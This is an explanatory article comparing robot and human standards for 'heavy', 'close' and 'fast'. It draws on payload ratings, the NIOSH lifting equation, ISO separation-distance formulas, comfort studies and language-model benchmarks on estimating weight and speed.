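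The gripper may also give out before the arm does. Two fingers that squeeze a box from the sides hold it only by friction, so they need

2*μF* ≥ *m*(*g* + *a*),

where *F* is the force of each finger and *μ* is the coefficient of friction, which is low for slippery surfaces. The Franka Hand grips with a continuous force of 70 N, according to a distributor's listing, Rapid Online's *Franka Research 3 Reference Force-sensitive Robotics System REV.0100*. If *μ* is 0.2, a plausible value for something smooth, the hand can hold about 2.9 kg at rest but only 1.7 kg at the acceleration above. If the fingers close 10 cm to one side of a 2 kg box's centre of gravity, the box also twists in the grip with a torque of about 2 N·m. A handle that hooks over a finger avoids much of this, so two boxes of equal weight can differ in how hard they are for the same robot to lift.

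### Payloads of current robots

Robot makers don't all report the same quantity. The table below covers a small arm, a mobile manipulator (an arm on a base that can move), a home humanoid and an industrial humanoid. The figures for Spot, a four-legged robot, come from Boston Dynamics (2023). Those for NEO come from 1X's *NEO Home Robot* and are converted from pounds.

| Robot | Type | Maker's figures | Date |
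|---|---|---|---|
| Franka Research 3 | Small arm | 3 kg rated | July 2026 |
| Spot with arm | Mobile manipulator | Up to 11 kg; 5 kg continuously at 0.5 m | July 2023 |
| NEO | Home humanoid | Lifts 70 kg; carries 25 kg; arm payload 8 kg | June 2026 |
| Atlas | Industrial humanoid | 50 kg "instant" capacity | 2026 |

Spot's continuous figure matches the worked example, since 5 kg at 0.5 m puts about 25 N·m on the shoulder. Boston Dynamics' *Arm and gripper specifications* gives both of Spot's lifting figures for 22 °C. A robot may also be able to move a box that is too heavy for it to lift. Spot's arm can drag up to 25 kg across carpet, because the floor then bears the weight. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, reports that a research humanoid from the Korean institute KAIST lifts 20 kg and pushes 35 kg.

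NEO has separate limits for arm payload, carrying and lifting. The 15 kg box is nearly twice the arm payload, well within the carrying limit, and about a fifth of the lifting limit. The carrying limit was 44 lb (20 kg) in 2024, according to IoT World Today's *Humanoid Robot Designed to Automate Home Chores*, and 55 lb (25 kg) by October 2025, when Fortune (2025) covered the start of preorders.

Repetition matters for robots too, because it wears out their drives. Unlike a tired muscle, a worn drive doesn't recover with rest and has to be replaced. 1X rates the tendon drives that move NEO's joints for 2 million cycles at their nominal load but 100,000 at three times that load, a twentieth as many.

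### What a person can safely lift

The nearest human equivalent of a payload rating is a formula from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). It is the subject of Waters, Putz-Anderson and Garg (1994), in *Applications Manual for the Revised NIOSH Lifting Equation*, which NIOSH updated in 2021. The formula gives a recommended weight limit (RWL) for two-handed lifting. Nearly all healthy workers could lift that weight over a substantial period, up to eight hours, without a higher risk of low back pain from lifting. Plenty of people can lift more than this, so the limit is closer in spirit to a robot's rated load than to its limiting load. The formula is

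RWL = 23 kg × HM × VM × DM × AM × FM × CM.

The 23 kg is the limit for an ideal lift. Each multiplier is at most 1 and lowers the limit as conditions get worse:

| Multiplier | What it depends on | Value |
|---|---|---|
| HM, horizontal | Distance *H* of the hands in front of the ankles, in cm | 25/*H*; 1 up to 25 cm, 0 beyond 63 cm |
| VM, vertical | Height *V* of the hands above the floor, in cm | 1 − 0.003 × \|*V* − 75\|; 0 above 175 cm |
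| DM, distance | Vertical distance *D* that the load travels, in cm | 0.82 + 4.5/*D*; 1 up to 25 cm, 0 beyond 175 cm |
| AM, asymmetry | Angle *A* of the load to the side of the body, in degrees | 1 − 0.0032*A*; 0 beyond 135° |
| FM, frequency | Lifts per minute, hours of work and height of the hands | From a table, 1 down to 0 |
| CM, coupling | Quality of the grip | 1 if good, 0.95 or 1 if fair, 0.90 if poor |

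Suppose someone lifts a box with good handles from a height of 75 cm to 100 cm, straight in front of the body, no more than once every five minutes and for less than an hour. If the hands are 25 cm in front of the ankles, every multiplier is 1 and the limit is 23 kg. If the hands are 50 cm in front, the horizontal multiplier is 25/50 = 0.5 and the limit falls to 11.5 kg. The 15 kg box is therefore within the limit at 25 cm but over it at 50 cm. The horizontal multiplier resembles the torque rule for the robot's shoulder because doubling the distance halves the permissible load.

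If the person holds the boxes at 50 cm and lifts five a minute for most of a shift, FM is 0.35 and the limit falls to about 4 kg, so even the 5 kg box is too heavy. Waters and colleagues divide the load's weight by the limit to get a lifting index, which is 1.25 for this box. NIOSH considers lifting with an index above 1 likely to raise the risk of back pain for some workers.

The 23 kg constant depends on the posture assumed for the ideal lift. In the 1981 version of the equation it was 90 lb (41 kg), and Roger Williams University attributes the reduction to a change in the minimum horizontal distance from 6 to 10 inches. Scaling 90 lb by 6/10 gives 54 lb, close to the present 51 lb (23 kg), so most of the drop of over 40% came from measuring the ideal lift further from the body.

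The equation doesn't cover one-handed lifting, lifting while kneeling, or carrying a load more than a step or two, so it applies to picking up a box in the storeroom but not to carrying it across the room.

### Age and sex

Carrying comes under an international standard, ISO's *Ergonomics — Manual handling* (2021), which also sets reference masses for occasional lifting in good conditions. The worker stands upright without twisting, keeps the load close and grips it between knuckle and elbow height. Above these masses, ISO treats the risk as high:

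| Age | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 45 | 20 kg | 25 kg |
| Under 20 or over 45 | 15 kg | 20 kg |

These limits are set for groups defined by age and sex, so they may not match an individual's strength. A fit woman of 50 may lift more easily than an unfit man of 30, although the man's reference mass is 10 kg higher. A man's limit drops by 5 kg once he is over 45, though his strength hardly changes from one day to the next. The standard doesn't address the needs of pregnant women or people with disabilities, so it may be of little use to a robot helping a speaker who is recovering from a back operation.

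ISO's method for assessing the risk to people applies only to objects of 3 kg or more, and the arm's whole payload range is at or below that weight. The 15 kg box does not exceed the reference mass for any of the four groups, yet many adults would call it heavy. People evidently use the word for weights well below the most they can safely lift.

A warning in Franka Robotics' *Hardware Manual Franka Research 3* (2026) also supports this. Under the heading "Heavy equipment", the manual warns that lifting the arm's control unit may injure people's backs, or their hands and feet if it falls. The unit weighs about 7 kg, which is more than twice what the arm can lift but less than a third of NIOSH's 23 kg limit. If "heavy" started at the same fraction of the arm's payload, a 1 kg box would be heavy for the arm. However, a cautious manufacturer's safety warning is only weak evidence of how people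 use "heavy" in everyday speech.

### Which body is stronger depends on the job

For one careful lift close to the body, the NIOSH limit for a person is 23 kg, about twice the most that Spot's arm can lift. For lifting five boxes a minute at a distance of 50 cm through most of a shift, the person's limit is about 4 kg, while Spot's arm has a continuous capacity of 5 kg at the same distance. The comparison is rough, because the human limit protects the back while the robot's presumably protects its motors, and a continuous rating doesn't guarantee a full shift of repeated lifts. Still, a box whose weight falls between those two limits could be too heavy for the person but not for the robot, even though the person's limit for a single lift is higher. For both, the weight at which "heavy" begins depends on posture, speed and repetition.

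## Why do "close" and "fast" each have more than one meaning for a robot?

Robot-relative "heavy" depends on how much the robot can lift, but "close" can depend on its ability to reach or to stop. A cup is close if the arm can reach it, whereas a person is close if the robot couldn't stop before touching them. Reach depends on the lengths of the arm's parts and how far its joints turn. Stopping depends on the robot's speed and brakes, and on how quickly the person is walking. If an arm reaches 0.85 m, a cup 1 m away is out of reach, but a person at the same distance may be too close for the robot to stop in time.

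"Close" has human-relative readings too. "Put the cup close to me" probably means within the speaker's reach, which is short if the speaker is lying in bed. "Don't come so close" may be about the speaker's comfort rather than reach or collisions, because people can feel uneasy near a robot even when it could easily stop in time.

### What an arm can reach

A reach of 0.85 m suggests a sphere around the shoulder with everything inside it within reach. The actual workspace, meaning the set of places the hand can get to, has a less regular shape. Take a simple arm with an upper part of 0.45 m and a lower part, including the hand, of 0.40 m. If the elbow bends by an angle *φ* from straight, the distance from shoulder to fingertips is

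*r* = √(0.45² + 0.40² + 2 × 0.45 × 0.40 × cos *φ*).

With the elbow straight, *r* is 0.85 m. If the elbow can bend by at most 150°, *r* never falls below about 0.23 m, so a cup 0.15 m from the shoulder is too close to reach.

The height of the shoulder also matters. If the shoulder is 0.33 m above the table, the outstretched arm slopes down and touches the tabletop at most 0.78 m away, measured along the table. Grasping a cup from above shortens the reach further. Suppose the last 0.20 m of the arm is the hand, which has to point straight down for this grasp. The wrist must then be directly over the cup, and it can extend only about 0.64 m out. The arm can therefore push a cup 0.70 m away but can't pick it up from above, so whether the cup is close depends on what the robot is supposed to do with it.

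*PhysVLM* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2025) computes a robot's workspace from the range of each joint and the geometry of the links. The software samples many combinations of joint angles, calculates where the hand ends up for each, and stores the results in a grid of small cubes. It then looks up each point from the robot's depth camera in the grid and shades the parts of the image that lie outside it. Without this help, general vision-language models score only about 55% on questions about reach. The grid records where the hand can be but not which way it can point, and the lookup doesn't test whether a shelf would block the elbow. A cup can therefore be inside the computed workspace and still be impossible to grasp.

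When a robot on wheels or legs moves, its workspace moves with it. The humanoid cannot reach a cup across the room from where it stands, but it can after a few steps.

### When a person is too close for the robot to stop

Engineers use a sum from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that ISO published in 2016, to calculate how far a robot must stay from a person. Most of that document is now part of ISO 10218-2, the current standard for industrial robot applications (ISO, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, 2025). Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the distance formulas moved into a binding annex. ISO still lists the 2016 document as published, but has labelled it "to be revised" since June 2025 (ISO, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*, 2016).

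The protective separation distance is

*S*ₚ = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*ᵣ.

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives the terms that depend on movement. In the table, *v*ₕ is the person's speed towards the robot, *v*ᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person, *T*ᵣ is the reaction time and *T*ₛ is the stopping time. In the example, a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and then takes 0.3 s to stop. The robot's numbers are illustrative.

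| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *S*ₕ = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) | The person's movement while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m |
| *S*ᵣ = *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| *S*ₛ | The robot's movement while it brakes | 0.15 m |
| *C* | How far a hand or other body part can get past the sensor before the sensor detects it | 0.30 m together with the two *Z* terms |
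| *Z*_d and *Z*ᵣ | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | Included above |
| *S*ₚ | Protective separation distance | 1.19 m |

The braking distance of 0.15 m assumes steady braking, in which the arm's average speed is half its initial speed (0.5 × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15). *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* simplifies the formula in the same way and gives a typical robot position error of 0.1 mm, so nearly all of *Z* comes from uncertainty about the person's position.

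The protective distance of 1.19 m is measured from whichever moving part is nearest to the person, while the arm's 0.85 m reach is measured from the shoulder. If the arm is fully stretched towards someone, that person has to be at least 0.85 + 1.19 = 2.04 m from the shoulder.

The part nearest to a person may be a tool or load rather than the robot itself. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* includes the tool, and anything attached to it, in the space that a stopping robot may sweep through. A robot carrying a curtain rail can therefore be too close to someone who is well away from its hand. A robot can also get closer to someone by extending its arms, without moving its base. In *CALM* (2026), a humanoid walked towards people from 3.5 m away, with its hands either level with its torso or up to 45 cm in front of it.

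### Whose speed is in the formula?

The person's movement accounts for 0.64 m of the 1.19 m, so this reading of "close" is only partly robot-relative. How far the person gets depends on their speed and on how long the robot takes to brake. When no sensor measures the person's speed, the calculation uses 1.6 m/s at distances above 0.5 m and 2.0 m/s below it (Bricher and Müller, 2025, *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*). These figures represent a typical adult, regardless of who is approaching the robot.

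Assuming a lower speed for the person shortens the required distance. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* assumes 0.8 m/s because the working area is small. The system's reaction and stopping times total 0.23 s, so it allows 0.18 m for the person's movement. A person who lunged forward at 1.6 m/s would cover 0.37 m in that time.

ISO 13855, the general standard on where to place safety devices, covers people aged 14 and over and excludes running, jumping and falling (ISO (2024) notes that other ways of approaching can be faster). A child running at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 m in the 0.4 s that the example arm needs to stop, and the protective distance would have to be 1.75 m. ISO 10218-2 is narrower still and applies only to industrial workplaces where the people allowed near the robot are working adults. That includes a factory storeroom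 but not a kitchen, though the same arithmetic applies in both.

A humanoid's stopping time is hard to determine. An arm bolted to a table can brake and hold still, but a walking robot also has to stay upright. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the stopping time depends on how the robot balances and where it is in its stride, so engineers can only use the longest time they have measured. The robot's walking speed also adds to the person's when they approach each other. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 introduced a calculation called the dynamic separation distance for moving machines like these.

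### How "close" depends on "fast"

If the example arm slows to 0.25 m/s and brakes just as hard, it stops in 0.075 s instead of 0.3 s. Including the robot's reaction time, the person has 0.175 s to approach and covers 0.28 m at 1.6 m/s. Adding the 0.025 m the arm travels before it starts braking, the 0.009 m it travels while braking and 0.30 m of allowances gives a required separation of 0.61 m, about half the earlier distance. A person standing 1 m from the arm's hand is therefore too close when the arm moves at 1.0 m/s but far enough away when it moves at 0.25 m/s.

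For this arm, the whole sum reduces to

*S*ₚ = 0.46 + 0.58*v* + 0.15*v*²,

with the arm's speed *v* in m/s and the distance in metres. One can also start from the distance and solve for the speed. If the person is 1 m away, the arm may move at up to 0.78 m/s, and at 0.85 m the limit is 0.58 m/s. In this sense "fast" has no fixed threshold, even for one robot and one person. A movement at 0.7 m/s becomes too fast when the person takes half a step forward.

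Some robot cells adjust the robot's speed continuously as a person's distance changes. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a laser scanner with an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops when someone enters the inner field and runs at normal speed when the outer field is clear. In between, its speed increases linearly with the person's distance. If the fields end at 0.6 m and 1.4 m, the robot runs at half its normal speed when a person is 1.0 m away.

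The calculation is cautious because it assumes the person walks straight at the robot until the robot has stopped. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) measured how much this caution slows a robot. They simulated an arm picking up and putting down objects for 15,000 seconds near a person whose movements they had recorded. With an assumed speed of 1.6 m/s for the person, a reaction time of 0.15 s, braking of 2.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.25 m, the usual rule stops the arm whenever the person is within 0.49 m. Under this rule, the arm averaged 15% of its planned pace and completed 41 laps. A controller that predicted the person's movement from their acceleration, and could swerve, completed 994 laps on the same recording. However, it strayed far from the planned path, which in a real cell could mean hitting a wall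 or confusing the person nearby.

### Fast for a joint, a hand or a base

A robot's motors turn joints, so their speed is an angle per second, and the speed of the hand depends on how far it is from the joint:

*v* = *ω* × *r*.

If the shoulder turns at 1 radian (57°) per second, a hand 0.85 m from it moves at 0.85 m/s, while a hand tucked in at 0.2 m moves at 0.2 m/s. A robot told to turn a joint slowly can therefore still move the end of its arm quickly. If the arm is on a moving base, the base's speed adds to the hand's when both move in the same direction.

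Robot bases move at speeds close to walking speed. *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* (Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados, 2026) compared recordings of robots among pedestrians in Lausanne, Seoul, Stanford and Austin. The most common walking speeds ranged from 2.5 to 4.5 km/h, and the Austin robots mostly drove at about 5.4 km/h. The table lists these speeds in metres per second, alongside others from robots and safety calculations.

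| What is moving | Speed |
|---|---|
| Industrial robot at what ISO 10218-2 calls "reduced speed" | At most 0.25 m/s |
| Humanoid walking towards people in *CALM* | 0.40 m/s |
| Pedestrians at the four sites, most common speeds | 0.7 to 1.25 m/s |
| Robots in Austin | About 1.5 m/s |
| Person walking, in safety calculations | 1.6 m/s |
| Person reaching with a hand or arm, in safety calculations | 2.0 m/s |

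The example arm's hand moves at 1.0 m/s, which is the pace of an ordinary walk and half the speed allowed for a person's reach. That isn't fast by either human standard, but it is four times the limit for reduced speed. The Austin robots overtook most of the people around them, but a jogger would call them slow. If someone says "go faster" to a robot that is driving while holding out a tray, they could mean the base or the arm, and only one of those may be able to go faster.

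### Why a slow movement can still hurt

A robot can protect people either by keeping its distance or by limiting how hard it touches them. ISO calls the second method power and force limiting. ISO 10218-2 keeps the 2016 specification's force and pressure limits for 29 body regions. These limits are now in an annex that is formally only informative, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the binding text refers to the annex and requires contact forces to be measured.

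Those limits depend on whether the body part can move away. In a transient contact, the robot hits an arm, for example, and the arm recoils, whereas in a quasi-static contact the robot traps the arm against a table or wall.

For a transient contact, one can turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body part as a spring. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) lists the quantities involved: the maximum force *F*, the spring constant *k* of the body region, and the effective masses of the robot and the body part, *m*ᵣ and *m*ₕ. A spring pressed with force *F* stores the energy *F*²/(2*k*). The collision delivers ½*μv*², where *v* is the speed at which the robot and the body part meet and *μ* combines the two masses:

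1/*μ* = 1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ.

Setting the energies equal gives the highest permissible speed:

*v* = *F* / √(*μk*).

A robot's effective mass is the mass a person would feel at the point of contact. It includes the load and part of the arm's mass, so even an empty gripper isn't light. Suppose, for illustration, that the force limit is 140 N, the spring constant is 25,000 N/m and the effective mass of the body part is 40 kg.

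| Robot's effective mass | Highest speed on contact |
|---|---|
| 5 kg, with nothing in the hand | 0.42 m/s |
| 8 kg, with a 3 kg load | 0.34 m/s |
| 20 kg, with the 15 kg box | 0.24 m/s |

A load that passes the capability check therefore lowers the speed at which the robot can safely touch someone. The humanoid can carry the 15 kg box without strain, and its motors may be able to move it much faster than 0.24 m/s, but anything above that speed is too fast for the person in its way. The safe speed is also lower for a stiffer part of the body. With three times the spring constant and the same force limit, even the empty hand could safely move at only 0.24 m/s. A sharp edge requires a still lower speed because it concentrates the same force on a smaller area.

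If the robot traps a hand, its speed matters less than the force its motors keep applying. The strongest joints of the Franka arm can exert a torque of up to 87 N·m, which produces a force of almost 220 N at 0.4 m from the joint. However slowly the joint turns, the arm can apply that force unless it detects the contact and stops. A movement slow enough for a person to dodge in the middle of a room can therefore still hurt them if it traps their hand against a shelf.

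Bricher and Müller combine distance and contact limits. Their system estimates how far each part of a person's body is from the robot and, instead of stopping the arm, slows it to a speed at which contact with the nearest part would be tolerable, so they leave the stopping term out of the distance formula. In a screwdriving task with a KUKA arm, the system shortened the work cycle by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment, but it isn't certified for use. For this system, a person counts as close when the robot has to slow down, which happens before it would have to stop.

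### What distances and speeds do people find comfortable?

Studies of comfort define "close" by the standard of the person the robot approaches. Many start from the distances the anthropologist Edward Hall described between people: up to 0.45 m for intimate contact, up to 1.2 m for personal contact and up to 3.6 m for social contact. Hall stressed that these distances vary with culture and situation.

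To find out how near a robot may pass, Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, had 32 people walk down a corridor while Pepper, a wheeled humanoid, came the other way at 0.35 m/s. The passing distance, measured between the centres of the robot and the person, ranged from 50 to 130 cm. Average comfort on a 7-point scale was 4.1 at 50 cm and rose to 6.7 at 110 cm, with no significant gains from one step to the next beyond 90 cm. A rating of 6 corresponded to about 80 cm, which left a gap of roughly 36 cm between the robot and the person. (The choice of 6 as acceptable was arbitrary, as Neggers and colleagues acknowledge.)

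The order of the trials also affected the ratings. People were less comfortable when the robot came nearer with each pass than when it moved further away with each pass, particularly at short distances. So even one person's threshold for "too close" depends on what the robot did just before. In a second experiment, with an industrial robot, comfort fell as the robot's speed rose, and people liked being overtaken less than being passed head-on.

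Outside the laboratory, Wojcikiewicz and colleagues found that people stayed farther from faster robots. In the Lausanne recordings, the closest distance grew by about 0.4 m for every extra 1 m/s of robot speed when the street was fairly empty, and by 0.2 m when it was crowded. The speed of other pedestrians made much less difference. The study was observational, and the robots at its four sites differed in looks as well as speed. The Lausanne increase is better evidence for an effect of speed than the differences between sites, because it comes from a single type of robot.

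Studies of robots that approach a person directly agree less well. *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, a review of how robots move among people, cites Butler and Agah, who found 0.25 to 0.4 m/s most comfortable and speeds above 1 m/s uncomfortable. But Sardar and colleagues found that people trusted a robot more when it approached at 1.0 m/s than at 0.4 m/s. Both results could hold, because trust and comfort aren't the same. Rossi and colleagues found that people who were sitting accepted a shorter stopping distance than people who were walking, so a single comfortable distance per person would not account for whether the person is sitting or walking.

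### Where comfort and stopping distance disagree

At Pepper's speed of 0.35 m/s, the example arm would need a protective distance of 0.68 m. Neggers and colleagues' participants were comfortable with about half that. Pepper has different brakes from the example arm, and it was passing people to one side, whereas the formula is for someone walking straight into the robot. Participants could see that Pepper would miss them if it kept to its line, but not how quickly it would stop if they stumbled towards it, which is the possibility the protective distance covers.

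Speed also affects the two distances differently. Between 0.25 and 1.0 m/s, the arm's protective distance grows by about 0.77 m for each 1 m/s of speed, nearly twice as steeply as the distance pedestrians kept in a quiet street and almost four times as steeply as in a crowd. People in a crowd tolerate a nearer robot because they have nowhere else to go, but the robot still needs the same distance to stop. A robot that learned what "close" means from the distances people keep in crowds would underestimate its stopping distance.

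A robot can also be too close for a person even when it has room to stop. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which many adults stopped within Hall's personal distance of a mechanical-looking robot, while children stopped in the social zone, at least 1.2 m away. The example arm, moving at 0.25 m/s, could stop in time for anyone walking up to it from 0.61 m. A child who wants the arm kept twice that far away is still using "close" correctly, and better brakes wouldn't change the child's preference.

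## What do language models assume about weight, size and speed from human text?

If nobody specifies how many kilograms count as heavy, a planner has to rely on what its language model learned from text. The model may have learned roughly what objects weigh, such as that a full toolbox weighs several kilograms, and which objects people call heavy. It may also be able to adjust its standard for "heavy" when someone describes a different body, so that the 5 kg box is heavy for the arm that lifts 3 kg but not for the humanoid.

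A model can have one of these abilities without the others. For instance, it can know a box's exact weight without knowing whether "heavy" means heavy for a person or heavy for a robot. Most published tests measure knowledge of weights and sizes, and a high score on them is not evidence that a model can judge what is heavy or large relative to a different body.

### What people leave out

People seldom write that a house is bigger than its owner, because readers already know it. Because of this tendency, known as reporting bias, a model's training text often doesn't state ordinary sizes and weights directly. In *Verb Physics*, Forbes and Choi (2017) inferred them from verbs instead. "Tyler entered his house" implies that the house is bigger than Tyler. "*x* threw *y*" usually implies that *x* is larger and heavier than *y*, and that *y* moves faster.

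Crowd-workers judged such implications for 813 sentence patterns built from 100 verbs. They also compared 3,656 pairs of objects by size, weight, strength, rigidness and speed. Forbes and Choi's system used each kind of knowledge to infer the other. For example, if texts often describe people throwing basketballs, then knowing that people outweigh basketballs is evidence that throwers outweigh what they throw. Starting from labels for 5% of the object pairs and 20% of the patterns, the system chose the right weight relation for 76% of the test pairs. A classifier that used only word vectors was right for 67%, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 55%. For speed, the system scored 61%, slightly less than the classifier.

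The method compares weights without estimating them in kilograms, and it doesn't address where "heavy" starts. But it suggests how a model could pick up a human scale without anyone intending it. What someone can throw, carry or enter depends on their body, and in most text people are the ones doing these things. A model that learns about weight from such sentences learns it partly through what people can do with objects.

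### Early tests of language models

*oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) gave large pre-trained models sentences with a missing word, such as one comparing the size of an airplane with that of a house, and checked whether "larger" or "smaller" was the more probable filler. In a similar test with people's ages, the best model, RoBERTa-large, chose correctly between "younger" and "older" 98% of the time, but only for ages between about 15 and 105. It failed badly outside that range. Age has little to do with lifting, but a model with a human-scale prior might similarly do well on the magnitudes of ordinary human life and badly on others.

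In the same year, *How Large Are Lions?* by Elazar and colleagues looked at distributions over quantities. A distribution is more useful than a comparison because it can supply a standard for a comparison class, such as the minimum weight that counts as heavy for a suitcase.

*Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on mass, temperature and hardness. The mass test had 654 comparisons, such as whether a hair dryer is heavier than a red Lego brick. OPT-175B, a large model trained only on text, scored 50.2%, which is no better than guessing. BLIP, a model trained on images with captions, scored 83.9% with less than a thousandth of the parameters, even though the test used only words. However, 16 labelled examples raised a small text model, BERT, from chance to about 65%, so some of the failures may have come from the question format.

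The objects in this test weighed between 0.026 lb (12 g) and 2.664 lb (1.2 kg), so even the small arm could lift all of them. Li, Xu and colleagues chose pairs of objects that differed by more than 1 lb (0.45 kg) so that people could feel the difference. The test therefore reflects the sensitivity of people's hands but not their strength, which is what matters for the storeroom.

### PhysObjects: which object is heavier?

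In *Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2023), Gao, Sarkar and colleagues trained a model for use with a robot. Their dataset, PhysObjects, covers household objects in frames from first-person videos. It contains 39,600 annotations from crowd-workers and 417,000 generated automatically.

The instructions defined mass as how heavy an object is, including anything inside it. Workers saw pictures of two objects in their surroundings and chose the heavier one, or answered that the two were about equal or that the pictures didn't make it clear. Three workers judged each pair, and at least two of them agreed on 94% of the mass pairs and all three on 59%. Nobody lifted or weighed anything, so these labels are human judgements from pictures. The automatic labels also came from people's general knowledge. The researchers put televisions, microwave ovens, tables, nightstands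 and chests of drawers in a high tier and objects such as pens, laptops and frying pans in a low tier, then labelled every object in the high tier as heavier than every object in the low tier.

Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned a vision-language model, InstructBLIP, on these comparisons. For mass, the prompt was "Is this object heavy?" They turned the model's answer into a score,

*s* = P(yes) / P(no),

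and trained it so that the scores predicted which object people would pick:

P(object 1 is heavier) = *s*₁ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂).

This training teaches the model an order, but not where "heavy" starts. The model is more likely to answer "yes" than "no" whenever the score is above 1, so multiplying every score by the same number can turn a "no" into a "yes" while leaving all the predicted comparisons unchanged. The table shows two invented sets of scores for the storeroom.

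| | 2 kg box | 5 kg box | 15 kg box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of scores | 0.1 (not heavy) | 0.5 (not heavy) | 4 (heavy) |
| The same scores times four | 0.4 (not heavy) | 2 (heavy) | 16 (heavy) |

Both sets give an 83% probability that people will judge the 5 kg box heavier than the 2 kg one, and 89% that they will judge the 15 kg box heavier than the 5 kg one. But the first set puts the cut-off for "heavy" where many adults might, and the second puts it at the arm's payload limit. Collecting more comparisons like these could not show which cut-off is right. The trained model's cut-off, if it has one, probably comes from InstructBLIP's earlier training on human text and images, though the fine-tuning may have moved it by accident.

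Accuracy on the crowd-workers' mass comparisons rose from 62.2% to 80.0%. The test set had at most 56 such pairs, so the gain is ten pairs or fewer. A text-only language model that saw the objects' names and 128 worked examples, but no images, reached 73.3%. Much of what the workers knew about weight could therefore be inferred from the names alone.

The gains in planning were larger. GPT-4 received a list of the objects in a scene, asked the vision-language model questions about them, and wrote a plan. Someone outside the research team judged the plans for 51 tasks. GPT-4 got 33.3% right without a vision-language model, 56.9% with the original InstructBLIP and 88.2% with the fine-tuned version. On a real Franka arm, successes rose from four to nine out of ten tasks. Only two of those ten tasks involved weight, and both required ranking the objects, without a threshold for "heavy" or "light".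 One was to move the three heaviest objects aside, and the other was to put the two lightest into a container.

The planner's prompt for the 51 tasks did use "heavy" to set a limit, describing a household robot "able to move most household objects, but not large or heavy furniture". It gives no payload, and the description fits an adult better than an arm that lifts 3 kg. This didn't matter in this part of the study, because the evaluator judged written plans that no robot had to carry out. Gao and colleagues point out that the model's outputs aren't tied to real physical quantities, which a robot would need to tell whether an object is too heavy to pick up. PhysObjects is therefore good evidence that training on human comparisons improves a planner's knowledge of objects, but it isn't evidence about whose strength the planner uses to judge what is "heavy".

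### How accurately do newer models estimate weight and speed?

In newer tests, models estimate actual quantities. In *PhysQuantAgent*, Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026) filmed about 300 everyday objects, from about 1 g to 5 kg, and had vision-language models estimate their mass in kilograms. The score for each object is the smaller of the true and estimated masses divided by the larger, so 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.721 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.778. Drawing measured lengths on the image raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average to 0.754, and drawing a box around the object raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 0.806.

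A ratio of 0.778 would mean estimating a 2.5 kg object at either 1.9 or 3.2 kg. The higher estimate would wrongly rule the object out for the arm. An underestimate by the same ratio would put a 3.5 kg object at 2.7 kg, and the arm would try to lift something over its limit. Half the objects in the test weighed less than 80 g, and for objects that light, such errors matter for setting the grip but not for staying within the payload limit. Closed boxes like those in the storeroom are probably harder to estimate, because their weight depends on contents the camera can't see.

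In one sample answer, a model estimated the mass of a pair of kitchen tongs by multiplying a volume of about 100 cm³ by a density of 1.2 g/cm³, which gave 0.12 kg. This calculation doesn't take anyone's strength into account, so a model could become very good at it without learning anything about what people or robots find heavy.

Speed is harder because a single picture doesn't show it. In *QuantiPhy*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models short videos and one known quantity, such as an object's size, and asked for another, such as its speed. A model can use the known size to convert pixels to metres and then calculate the speed. An answer's score is the percentage of ten error margins, ranging from 90% down to 5%, that it falls within, so an answer that is 45% off scores 50 out of 100. The best model, ChatGPT-5.1, scored 53.1 overall, and people scored 55.6.

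A 45% error in estimating speed would matter if a robot relied on the estimate near people. The example arm needs 0.4 s to react and stop. In that time, someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.64 m, but a model that estimated their speed at 0.88 m/s would predict only 0.35 m.

*SceneRuler* (2026) relies less on its vision-language model for numbers. The model describes the structure of the scene, while the magnitudes come from a stated quantity, conventions, typical sizes for a class of object, or fitting the description to the video.

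### When ordinary expectations are wrong

Some ordinary expectations don't hold for robots. A robot that reaches as far as a person may be unable to lift a bag of potatoes. Researchers have tested how language models handle surprising facts about size, but not about strength.

*Probing Physical Reasoning with Counter-Commonsense Context* (Kondo, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2023) compares GPT-3 with people on sentences that either fit or contradict the ordinary sizes of objects. In one contradictory case, a key box contains a monitor, so the box must be bigger than the monitor. GPT-3 named the larger object 85.6% of the time when the sentence fitted ordinary sizes and 41.5% when it didn't, while people scored about 80% in both cases. On the contradictory sentences, GPT-3 was right 56.7% of the time when they included words such as "in" or "into", and 29.6% when they didn't. With only two possible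 answers, 29.6% is well below chance, which means GPT-3 usually gave the answer that would have been right in an ordinary situation.

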